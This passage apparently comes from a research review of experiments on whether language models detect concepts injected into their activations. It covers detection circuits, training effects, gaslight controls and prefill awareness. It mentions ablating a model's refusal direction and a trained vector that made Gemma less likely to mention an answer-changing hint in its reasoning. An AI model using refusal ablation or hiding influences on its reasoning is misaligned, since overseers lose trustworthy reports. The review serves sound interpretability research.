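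The matched filter accounts for this pattern. If a detector has a filter for $v$ and someone injects $u$, the score changes by $\alpha\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} u$. In the simplest case, where activations scatter equally in all directions and both vectors have length 1, this equals $\alpha$ times their cosine similarity. With the illustrative numbers from before, the filter detects a vector at strength 4 95% of the time if it points along $v$, 68% of the time at a similarity of 0.699, and 12% of the time at 0.287. The trained model's detection rate falls in much the same way, though it is even lower for PCA.

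Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to detect certain directions, not anomalies in general. That is right about this model, but its training partly caused this. An eighth of the detection examples taught it to deny an injection when the vector was random, which is one kind of anomaly. Training without those examples might have produced a broader detector.

### One shared direction

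A vector for "anger" and a vector for "violin" start out pointing in different directions, but a model that detects both has to begin both answers in much the same way. To see how this happens in Gemma 2 9B, Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared the activation with and without the injection at each later layer:

$$\Delta_c^{(\ell)} = h_{\text{steered}}^{(\ell)} - h_{\text{clean}}^{(\ell)}$$

This difference is what remains of the injection of concept $c$ by layer $\ell$. Averaging it over the training concepts at the last layer gives what they call the detection direction. For 18 concepts that were not in the training, the similarity between the difference and this direction rose steadily, from about 0.2 at the layer of injection to about 0.75 thirteen layers later. No single layer produced a jump, and switching off the five most important attention heads at any layer changed detection by less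 than 3%. (A head is one of the several separate attention operations that each layer runs side by side.)

A simple formula predicts where a vector ends up. The researchers fitted a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $b$ so that

$$\Delta_c^{(41)} \approx A v_c + b$$

where layer 41 is the last one. On new concepts, the prediction had a similarity of 0.85 to the true difference, compared with 0.44 for a formula that only lengthened or shortened $v_c$. They also tried using $b$ alone. The best constant guess is the average difference, which is the detection direction itself, so it ought to score around 0.75. The reported score is 0.31, which suggests that they did not take the two measurements in quite the same way.

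Skipping the intermediate layers and adding the predicted vector directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, against 0.502 for an ordinary injection and 0.348 for no injection. Adding the original concept vector at layer 41 had no such effect. So the model needs the intermediate layers to turn the concept vector into something that leads to a report.

By layer 41, however, what the activations converge on is very close to the report itself. For "anger", the transformed vector raised the score of "Yes" by 96 and lowered the score of "No" by 156, while the original vector hardly affected either. When many runs end in the same answer, their activations just before the answer will resemble one another. The more informative findings are that the convergence is gradual and that a formula fitted to some concepts predicts it for others.

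Such a formula predicts how the untrained Gemma 2 9B transforms injected vectors almost as well, with a similarity of 0.79. The resulting vector points in a different direction from the trained model's, and adding it to the trained model does not trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing computation rather than building a new one. That is plausible, but any network that carries a disturbance forward smoothly would probably pass the same test.

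### A circuit that nobody trained for detection

Gemma3-27B detects injections without any of this training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and strength 4, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 38.2% of injections, but it detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It reported "garlic" in every trial and "silk" in none.

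To find which parts of the network matter, the researchers replaced the output of one part at a time with its average output in unsteered runs. Besides attention, each layer contains an MLP, which processes each token position separately. Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any single part. The layer 45 MLP was also the only part whose output noticeably increased the number of claims when copied from a steered run into an unsteered one.

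The researchers then looked inside the MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They calculated how strongly each transcoder feature pushes the answer toward "No" and away from "Yes", and they call the 200 features that push hardest toward "No" *gate features*. In ordinary text, the most important gate feature is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "oh no".

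Gate features are most active when there is no injection. They become less active as the injection gets stronger, which makes the model more likely to report one. When the researchers reset all 200 to their values without the injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The reverse experiment partly worked. Copying only the gates' values from a steered run into an unsteered one made the model claim an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

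Resetting the 200 features that push most strongly toward "Yes" made no measurable difference. The model therefore seems to report an injection mainly because something has removed its default "No".

A much larger and more diffuse set of features in the layers just after the injection, which the paper calls *evidence carriers*, makes the gates less active. Each evidence carrier becomes more active as the injection pushes further along a particular direction. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite" and one for astronomy that responds to "constellations". Others respond to several concepts, including features for interjections and informal turns of phrase. Each has little effect by itself, and the researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to bring detection down from 38.6% to 13.8%.

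Two layers of features are necessary because the gates respond to injections in opposite directions. A single feature of this type can only rise or fall as the activation moves along a line, and cannot peak in the middle. Two carriers that respond to opposite pushes can produce a peak between them. As a made-up example, let $x$ be how far the injection moves the activation along one direction, and let

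$$c_+ = \max(0, x), \qquad c_- = \max(0, -x), \qquad g = \max(0,\ 5 - c_+ - c_-)$$

Without an injection, $x = 0$ and the gate $g$ is at 5, so the model outputs "no". The first carrier lowers the gate to 1 at $x = 4$, and the second carrier does the same at $x = -4$. A circuit like this would explain Lindsey's finding that Claude Opus 4.1 detected reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals, although nobody has traced the circuit in a Claude model.

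To test the link between the two sets directly, the researchers reset the carriers connected to the most important gate, which roughly doubled the gate's activity under injection. This happened both for "trees", which the model detects 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detects. So injecting "monuments" does suppress the gate, but apparently not enough for the model to detect it. However, the gate's activity correlates only weakly with which concepts the model detects (−0.23), so much of the difference between garlic and silk must have another source.

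### Could it be a single direction?

A simpler explanation would be that one direction in the network produces the model's "yes" answers, and the detected concepts are the ones whose vectors happen to point that way. To test this, the researchers took the direction that best separates the average detected concept from the average undetected one, and split each concept vector into the part along that direction and the remainder. They then swapped these parts between detected and undetected concepts.

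Detection does not depend on the one direction alone. Exchanging the part along it between concepts the model usually detects and concepts it usually misses narrowed the gap in detection without reversing it, and so did exchanging the remainder. For the usually detected concepts, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0% when they received the other group's part along the direction, and to 44.4% when they received the other group's remainder. For the usually missed concepts, detection rose from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%, respectively.

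In the second test, the researchers subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the result, then injected its opposite. A detector that relies on a single direction could respond to at most one of these. The model responded to both for 23.3% of pairs of usually detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of usually missed concepts.

A single direction explains a substantial part of detection, though these tests rule it out as the whole explanation. A vector's position along this direction accounts for about 31% of the variation in detection between concepts, compared with 62% for the best prediction from transcoder features. The direction seems related to confidence. It raises the scores of words such as "facts" and lowers those of words such as "confused", and steering along it makes the model's answers more assertive. Some concepts may therefore be detected more often partly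 because injecting them makes the model sound more confident.

### Naming the concept

The gates matter much less for naming the concept than for detecting it. Resetting them removed about three quarters of detections, but in trials with a prefilled claim to detect a thought, it reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the evidence carriers reduced correct naming further, to 38.3%, as expected if some of them carry information about the particular concept.

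Detection works best when the concept is injected in the middle layers, perhaps because enough layers remain for the carriers and gates to act. Naming keeps improving as the injection moves toward the last layers, where the concept vector can affect the next word almost directly. This account fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that Qwen3-235B often detects an injection and then guesses "apple", since the gates can open without the concept reaching the answer.

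### What post-training contributes

The gates respond much more weakly to injections in the base version of Gemma3-27B, which cannot tell injected trials from untouched ones. The ability to tell them apart must therefore come from post-training. To find out which stage produces it, the researchers studied OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a copy of the model from each stage of its training.

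Each copy's score is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, so 0 means it claimed an injection equally often with and without one. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo scored −11.5 points, meaning it claimed an injection less often when there was one. This may be partly because the grader counted garbled answers as denials, and injection makes garbled answers more common. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), OLMo scored +9.8.

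Supervised fine-tuning makes the answers in its training data more likely. DPO works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap between the two answers counts. DPO rewards only a change in that gap, so if training raises both log-probabilities by 2, the loss stays at its starting value of 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and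 that of the rejected one by 1, the loss falls to 0.644 with $\beta = 0.1$. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers would treat the two cases as equally good.

The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo themselves on 5,000 such pairs, changing one part of the recipe at a time.

| Training | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---:|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
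| DPO on the base model, skipping supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |
| DPO with the preferred answer picked at random | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Training appears to help because it contrasts better answers with worse ones. The frozen copy isn't necessary, and showing the model good answers without the contrast doesn't help. The subject of the pairs hardly matters. Training only on pairs in various languages gave +14.9, and training only on code gave +8.3, although neither has any obvious connection with injected thoughts.

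The part of this improvement from −11.5 to 0 could come only from a greater tendency to say no, because DPO brings the false-positive rate close to zero and a model that never makes false claims cannot score below zero. The further rise to +14.4 requires the model to say yes more often when there is an injection, which a tendency to say no would not produce. This fits the circuit, in which the model says "No" by default and injections weaken that default.

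Nobody has explained why learning to prefer better answers should lead to detection, and DPO doesn't reliably produce it. OLMo's score was about zero with $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.1. The best DPO run on the Gemma base model reached +4.6, while Google's own post-trained version scores +38.2, so something else in Google's post-training must account for most of the difference.

### Getting more out of the same model

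Post-training also teaches many assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings, which could make them deny an injected thought. To test this, the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B's activations. They found this direction, $r$, by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, and then subtracted each activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - w\,\frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

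With $w = 1$, nothing remains along $r$. The researchers tuned $w$ for different groups of layers to limit the damage to the model.

At strength 2, the modification raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept correctly in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because strength 2 is a weak setting for the unmodified model, which detects about 38% of injections at strength 4. The modified model becomes incoherent at higher strengths, so comparing each model at a setting that suits it gives a gain closer to 25 points than 53.

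False positives matter more when injections are rare. About 90% of the modified model's claims of an injection are correct if half of all trials contain one, but only about 8% are correct if one trial in a hundred does.

A second experiment supports the idea that learned denial is the cause. The researchers trained five models with DPO on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart of an inner state and the rejected answer denied it. After training, all five discriminated better at strength 2, with false positives still near zero. Training them to sound emotional also produced more claims, but many were false, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. So the improvement comes from what the models learn to say about themselves rather than from a more expressive style.

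The largest gain came from a *bias vector*, a single trained vector added at one layer in every run. The researchers trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. The rate at which the model detected steering rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate at which it also named the concept correctly rose by 54.7, with no false positives.

This is the best evidence that the model had an unused ability. The bias vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so the information about which trials contain one has to come from the rest of the network. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that fine-tuning in studies of this kind may install a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an ability the model already had. That objection is stronger against the LoRA training of Fonseca Rivera and Africa, which changes weights throughout the network, than against one constant vector.

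The bias vector makes the model better at reporting injections, but this doesn't mean the model knows more about itself in general. The vector also pushes the model toward answering "yes" and makes its answers shorter and more assertive. With the vector, the model detected 16.1% of cases where someone else had written text into its turn, down from 36.3% without it. It also became less likely to mention in its reasoning a hint that had changed its answer.

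The false-positive rate of zero depends on the trial number that begins each prompt. The researchers used only the numbers 1 to 10, and they found that some other numbers make the model report injections that never happened. For example, "Trial 30" reliably makes it report an injected thought about apples.

### Two mechanisms compared

In both Gemma models, the layers after the injection turn many different vectors into one common signal that determines whether the model answers yes or no. The trained detector ignores random vectors and responds to directions close to those in its training, while the circuit in Gemma3-27B responds to steering along many directions and often along their opposites. A formula such as $Av + b$ doesn't naturally produce a response to both a direction and its opposite, because reversing $v$ reverses $Av$. Testing the trained models with reversed vectors would be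 an easy way to find out whether the two mechanisms differ.

Some of the difference may come from the tools. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted a linear formula, so they could only find the linear part of the computation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used transcoders, which only approximate the model. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid this weakness in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* by tracing a ten-position version of the task to small groups of attention heads.

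Both accounts also leave out the matched filter's subtraction of $\mu(x)$, the activation that the prompt would normally produce. This subtraction separates an injected thought about constellations from an ordinary one. An evidence carrier for astronomy presumably also responds when a user asks about the stars, so its activity counts as evidence of an injection only if the model takes into account that nobody has mentioned them. In the experiments behind both mechanisms, the prompt is nearly always the same short question about injected thoughts, so a fixed baseline would be enough. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added a system message about a different concept, the trained model's accuracy fell to 70%. Neither study shows where in the network the model compares its activations with the context, or whether it does so at all.

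## What a report of steering shows

Some models report an injected concept more often when there is one, and it is tempting to conclude that they can observe their own internal states. That conclusion rests on two premises:

1. The model reports steering when someone steers it, and not otherwise.
2. The text is the same in both cases, so the cue must lie in the model's activations.

Even if both premises are true, they don't show that the model monitors itself. A report of steering might reflect sensitivity to anything unusual (the *anomaly account*), in which case strange text could trigger it just as a steering vector could. Or the report might rest on a representation of the model's own internal state (the *self-monitoring account*). The model would then represent the disturbance as something that has happened to its processing, instead of merely reacting to it.

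### A general push toward yes

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, challenge the first premise. They injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B while it read a short sentence such as "The door opens slowly", then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They compared the model's logits for "YES" and "NO", the scores it gives tokens before turning them into probabilities, instead of sampling an answer. Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 below "NO". The strongest injection at the first layer raised "YES" by 3.19 relative to "NO". Relative to the model's usual preference for "NO", this looked like detection with 97.3% accuracy.

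They then used the same injections while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the same setting, the score of "YES" rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. In this model, the injection changed the score of "YES" by the same amount whatever the question was. The 97.3% also describes a shift in scores rather than what the model would have said, since "YES" still scored 0.77 below "NO" on average.

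This result doesn't hold for every model. Lindsey found no such push toward "yes" in Claude Opus 4.1, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found none in Gemma-3-27B, where injections never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 factual questions. But questions with obvious answers are an easy test. Lederman and Mahowald used stranger questions, closer to the one about injected thoughts. They asked Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

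At many layers, the steered Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its detections there are weak evidence that it noticed the steering. The evidence at layer 30 is stronger. At the highest strength, the model claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials and agreed about the cow in 16.3%, but it reported an injection in itself more often than either. Its detection rate at that layer averaged 53.9% across strengths. A tendency to say yes to odd questions could explain much of that rate, but not all of it.

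A push toward answering yes can't help a model choose between several positions. Hahami and colleagues therefore showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which it was. They repeated each trial with the injection in every position, so the wording could not reveal the answer. Llama picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%.

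Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. Hahami and colleagues think that later layers need room to gather the signal before the network's processing weakens it. Llama's answers can therefore contain information about where an injection happened, even though its yes-or-no answer about whether there was one is uninformative.

### Eight models that did no better than chance

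In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara found no support for the first premise in eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He gave each model ordinary benchmark questions, altered its activations at one place, and asked it whether its computation had changed. Every altered run had a matching sham run with the same questions and no alteration.

Ferrara measured how well the answers separated altered runs from sham runs:

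$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{sham}})$$

Here $g$ measures how strongly the answer claims a change. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The result over 11,216 pairs of runs was 0.5007, and a statistical test put the true advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

That bound is weaker evidence than it looks. All 11,216 pairs come from two models, 7,570 from Qwen2.5-7B and 3,646 from Mistral-7B. In essentially every trial, Qwen said that nothing had changed. If a model always gives the same answer, every pair is a tie, and the formula returns exactly 0.5 with no uncertainty. The test on all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, too few to rule out a modest ability in any one of them.

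Ferrara's main experiments also disturbed the activations without injecting a recognisable concept. Lindsey's Claude models usually missed random vectors too, so Ferrara's null result is compatible with Lindsey's positive one. Ferrara's result still shows that small models can't be relied on to report every disturbance to their activations.

Ferrara also asked each model how confident it was in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence that nothing had changed was markedly lower when something had, and it separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The alteration affected what the model wrote about itself without changing its yes-or-no answer.

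### Why accuracy is not enough

The second premise is easier to establish. If the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and scores only the first word of the answer, the model has no text from which to infer the steering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel define *privileged access* as the requirement that a report depend on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain. They accept that steering experiments meet this requirement, but not that experiments in which models learn to predict their own activations do.

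They then argue that privileged access isn't enough, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody takes that as evidence of introspection. They say introspection in a strong sense also requires *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal.

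They compare this to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. A reflective program can use the values in its memory, as any program does, but it can also get a description of those values, such as their type, and act on that description.

Their example of a system without this ability is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length, or norm, of an activation passes a threshold. Adding a steering vector changes the length as follows:

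$$\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\alpha\, h \cdot v + \alpha^2 \lVert v \rVert^2$$

Suppose the activation $h$ has length 10, the steering vector $v$ has length 1, the strength is 8 and the threshold is 12. If the vector is at right angles to the activation ($h \cdot v = 0$), the new length is $\sqrt{164} \approx 12.8$, and the rule correctly prints its message. If most injections are like this one and activations are normally shorter than 12, the rule will do well on an ordinary test of detection, even though it only measures length. Its reports will be accurate and depend on the internal state, and the answer can't be inferred from the text.

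The rule fails in predictable ways. If $h \cdot v = -4$, the new length is $\sqrt{100 - 64 + 64} = 10$, the same as before, so the rule misses the steering. If an unusual prompt produces an activation of length 13, the rule gives a false positive. An experimenter who tested only typical injections and ordinary prompts would find neither mistake.

### The gaslight experiment

Singh and colleagues looked for the second kind of mistake in real models. Lindsey's experiment has only steered and unsteered trials, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, "gaslight", which leaves the activations unchanged and puts about twenty sentences before the question, such as "You are obsessed with [concept]" and "Nothing matters except [concept]".

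They used 32 concepts, including sushi, justice and Zurich, and first gave the models two possible answers, that a thought had been injected or that none had. The table shows how often three of the models claimed an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

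Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B came closest to Lindsey's result. They made few false claims on ordinary trials and a fair number of correct ones on injected trials, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections.

This part of the experiment is only weak evidence for the anomaly account. A model could reasonably answer yes if it has just read twenty sentences about sushi and can only say whether someone put a thought about a particular concept into its mind. So Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, and told the models that each kind of trial would occur a third of the time.

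None of the models could reliably tell injection from prompt manipulation. With the main prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B failed as well. Llama-3.1-8B labelled injected trials as injection 28.9% of the time and as prompt manipulation 30.0% of the time. In a version laid out as a conversation, Qwen2.5-72B answered that nothing had happened in 91.2% of injected trials and in every gaslight trial.

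The same conversational version gave the most informative result for Llama-3.1-70B:

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing done | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Concept injected | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported something unusual in most injected trials but chose the two explanations almost equally often. It still answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a gaslight prompt, so its answers contain some information about the source. This difference might reflect a limited ability to tell the two apart, or steering might disrupt the model and make its choice more random, pushing each of the three answers toward a third of trials.

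The gaslight row also fits poorly with the anomaly account. The manipulation is visible in the prompt, so a model can label these trials correctly without introspection, and a detector of anything unusual should have flagged them. In 55% of them, Llama answered that nothing had happened. With this wording, it seems not to have used obvious evidence in the text. That makes its reports less trustworthy but doesn't show what its detections of steering are based on.

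The depth of the injection may matter too. Singh and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B detected injections most accurately at layer 2 of 80. Lindsey got his best results about two thirds of the way through the layers. A vector added at layer 2 goes through nearly all the processing that an ordinary word does, so it may be especially hard to distinguish from a change in the text. Nobody knows whether Claude would pass a three-way test with a later injection.

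Singh and colleagues claim that success in the two-way test does not establish introspection, though they don't conclude that models lack it. They point out that a system could represent its own state accurately without knowing where that state came from, and that a model could learn to tell the two interventions apart without representing its states at all.

### Detecting something without knowing what

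Lederman and Mahowald reached a related conclusion from the models' wrong answers. Qwen3-235B's usual wrong guess was "apple", which was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common one, at 21.3% of its wrong answers. "Dog" was a common wrong guess for both models.

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "pear" is to "apple". Even excluding guesses of "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts, at 4.06 compared with 3.70 on a five-point scale. "Apple" seems to be a default word for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". But the prompt about injected thoughts does not produce "apple" by itself, since the word's probability never exceeded 0.014% at any layer without an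 injection.

Two further experiments support the idea that detecting steering is separate from naming the concept. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the concept's name, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In the other, they stopped steering before the answer began. Correct naming fell sharply but detection did not, which suggests that naming depends heavily on the steering vector still pushing the model toward the word.

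They conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guesses. They compare this to a 1977 proposal by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people often invent plausible explanations for their own mental processes.

The analysis of wrong guesses leaves out the trials in which the model named the concept correctly, and information about the concept is most likely to have reached the answer in those trials. Gemma-3-27B also does better than Qwen and Llama, naming injected concepts far more often than steering alone would explain. The concept clearly affects whether detection happens at all, since Gemma reports some concepts every time and others never. So "content-agnostic" describes what Qwen and Llama can usually report about an injection better than it describes what triggers the report.

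The "Bread." trials also bear on the anomaly account. In the control trials, the model's answer to an explanation of an experiment was the single word "Bread.", but there was no steering. Neither model claimed an injection in these trials, even though the odd answer was visible in the conversation. A detector of anything unusual should have responded to at least some of these answers.

These results and the gaslight results might be consistent if models report an injection when a concept is much more active than the conversation calls for, whatever made it active. Twenty insistent sentences may make a concept active enough to be reported, while one stray word may not. But this idea doesn't explain why Claude also detected reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning.

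### Which of ten positions?

Zou and colleagues designed a test with these objections in mind. The prompt lists ten unrelated words with labels from 0 to 9. They add a concept vector at one of the words or do nothing, and the model must answer with the label of the altered word or with "none". They score only the first token, so the model can't draw on text it has already written. A general push toward saying yes doesn't favour any one label.

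The table gives their results with the digits in order. The last two columns count any answer that names a position, right or wrong.

| Model | Correct position, concept vector | Correct position, random vector | Any position, random vector | Any position, nothing added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

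All three models located concept vectors far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, but their performance depended on the labels. Zou and colleagues also tried letters, number words and shuffled labels, and average accuracy over all six versions was between 44% and 66%. When they shuffled the digits, Llama named a position in 26 of 30 prompts with no added vector.

The random vectors were as long as the concept vectors, but they produced no more reports of steering than adding no vector did. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. The result does rule out a detector of length, like the threshold rule, which would have reported the random vectors because they were three to six times as long as the activations they were added to.

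Comparing a concept vector with a random vector of the same length doesn't rule out that the model is detecting unusual processing. Ferrara points out that the random vector disrupts the model less, because its direction is nearly at right angles to the directions the model uses. He therefore tried to adjust the strength of his random vectors until they changed the model's next-word predictions as much as the real intervention did. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Mistral-7B the random vectors changed the predictions about 40% more than intended. Zou and colleagues matched their random vectors only for length.

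The researchers also screened each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 words that were easiest to locate, but didn't filter the random vectors. The accuracy figures therefore apply to easily located concepts, and the gap between concept vectors and random ones would be smaller if the words were chosen at random.

In another control, the researchers replaced one of the ten words with the concept word and injected nothing. The models then picked that word at most 11% of the time, so its meaning alone doesn't produce the effect. The result provides little evidence about anomalies, though, because one more unrelated word in a list of unrelated words isn't unusual.

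### Can detecting an anomaly be introspection?

Zou and colleagues also reply directly to Singh and colleagues, disputing that anomaly detection and introspection are alternatives. In their view, detecting a change inside oneself is introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, which they take to exclude an answer that just translates the change directly into words.

The evidence that the answer isn't a direct translation comes from two groups of attention heads. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers controls whether the model names a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, mostly control which position it names.

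They tested this division by combining the middle-layer heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the other injected position in only 3% to 5%. When they reset the middle-layer heads to their values without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still carried the position.

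So a separate step determines whether the information about position reaches the answer. That makes the process more than a reflex, but it doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter requirement. A spelling checker could have the same structure, with one part that detects whether a list contains a misspelt word and another that finds it, but it would be odd to say that the checker represents its own states.

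Much of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Lederman and Mahowald also count content-agnostic anomaly detection as a form of it, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes its circuit as genuine anomaly detection. All of these researchers could agree that some models respond to changes in their activations that don't show in the text. They disagree about whether to call this by a name that suggests self-knowledge. Experiments can settle whether the signal behind the report does anything that a signal for "this is unusual" would not.

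### Thoughts, text and pictures

In Lindsey's experiment with sentences, Claude models could often name the injected word when he asked for it and repeat the unrelated sentence when he asked for that. This looks more like self-monitoring, because the models could not have repeated the sentence correctly if the injection had overwritten their reading of the text.

The result shows that the injected word and the sentence remain separately available, and that the question determines which one the model reports. But the model may not need to represent one of them as a thought to do this. A steered model tends to say the injected word when someone asks for a word, and attention can copy a sentence from the prompt whatever else is active. The result doesn't require an anomaly detector either, so this experiment doesn't favour either account.

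Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked vision-language models to sort content by its source. Psychologists call people's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined *reality monitoring*. The three-field task tests for a similar ability, and its prompt states that an injected thought is separate from the image.

Gemma-3-27B can sometimes tell an injected thought from what it sees in an image. When shown a picture of a laptop and injected with "airplane", it reported seeing a laptop and having an injected thought about an airplane. At layer 33, it got both right in 9% of such trials. Layer 37 gave the best results with a plain grey image, but the model rarely named the thought correctly there when the image showed an object. With 108 real photographs, detection fell to 12.0%, from 47.2% with a grey image. The rate at which the model also named the thought correctly, without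 listing it as something it saw, fell from 41.7% to 1.9%.

The source that Gemma reported for the concept also depended on the strength of the injection. At half the best strength, Gemma never listed the concept as something it saw in the grey image, but at higher strengths it often did. A model that tracked where the concept came from should not start calling it visible just because the injection is stronger.

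The researchers then injected concepts at the positions that hold the image instead of those where the model writes its answer. Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. When the researchers asked for ordinary captions without mentioning injected thoughts, injected objects appeared in up to 87% of captions of photographs that didn't contain them. In the main task, these injections could make the model report seeing the object while rarely or never reporting an injected thought.

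These errors show that Gemma's "I detect an injected thought" is not a reliable sign that someone has intervened. Whether Gemma says it seems to depend on where in the network the concept is active, how strongly, and what else is in the input. The errors don't refute the self-monitoring account, though. An injection at the image positions may produce much the same internal state as a pizza in the image would, and a model that represented that state accurately would still report seeing pizza.

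### What would separate the two accounts

Another test of whether models can tell steering from text won't by itself settle whether their reports come from self-monitoring, because a self-monitor might not identify the source of its own state. Singh and colleagues list three properties of the internal signal behind the reports that would be better evidence. The signal should respond to the various kinds of disturbance that "my processing is abnormal" covers, not just one. Other parts of the network should use it, for instance to hedge an answer or change course. It should also follow the intervention itself rather than a side effect such as the length of the activation, which an experimenter can check with long unaltered activations and altered ones of normal length.

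Ferrara proposes a way to rule out another simple explanation, which is that the disturbance spreads to the output and makes certain words more likely, including the words of the report. He calls this *first-order leakage*. If $D$ is the amount by which an intervention changes the model's next-word predictions, the quantity to estimate is

$$m_0 = \lim_{D \to 0^+} \left[ P(\text{yes} \mid \text{altered}, D) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{sham}) \right]$$

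A value above zero would mean that the model still detects interventions too weak to measurably change its predictions. A sensitive anomaly detector could explain that, but leakage hardly could.

A decisive experiment would therefore have to measure and manipulate the signal itself. Researchers would first find the signal in a model that detects some injections without being trained to, such as Gemma3-27B. They would then compare how the signal responds to steering with how it responds to odd text that disrupts the model equally. Finally, they would strengthen and weaken the signal directly while the model did a task other than answering questions about injected thoughts.

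If the signal responded to odd text as much as to steering, and changing it affected only the answers about injected thoughts, the anomaly account would be enough to explain those answers. If it instead responded to many kinds of intervention but not to odd text, and turning it up lowered the model's confidence only in conclusions that relied on the disturbed activations, the model would be using the signal as information about its own processing. The anomaly account does not predict that. The closest existing result is that Qwen2.5-7B becomes less confident after an intervention, but ordinary damage to the computation could also cause this.

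## Noticing that the context has been altered

Prefilled text is visible in the model's context, but its source is not. Wang and colleagues define *prefill awareness* as the ability to distinguish text in the assistant's turn that someone else supplied or changed from text that the model produced itself in the current conversation. By this definition, text that the same model wrote in an earlier conversation counts as foreign if an experimenter pastes it into a new one.

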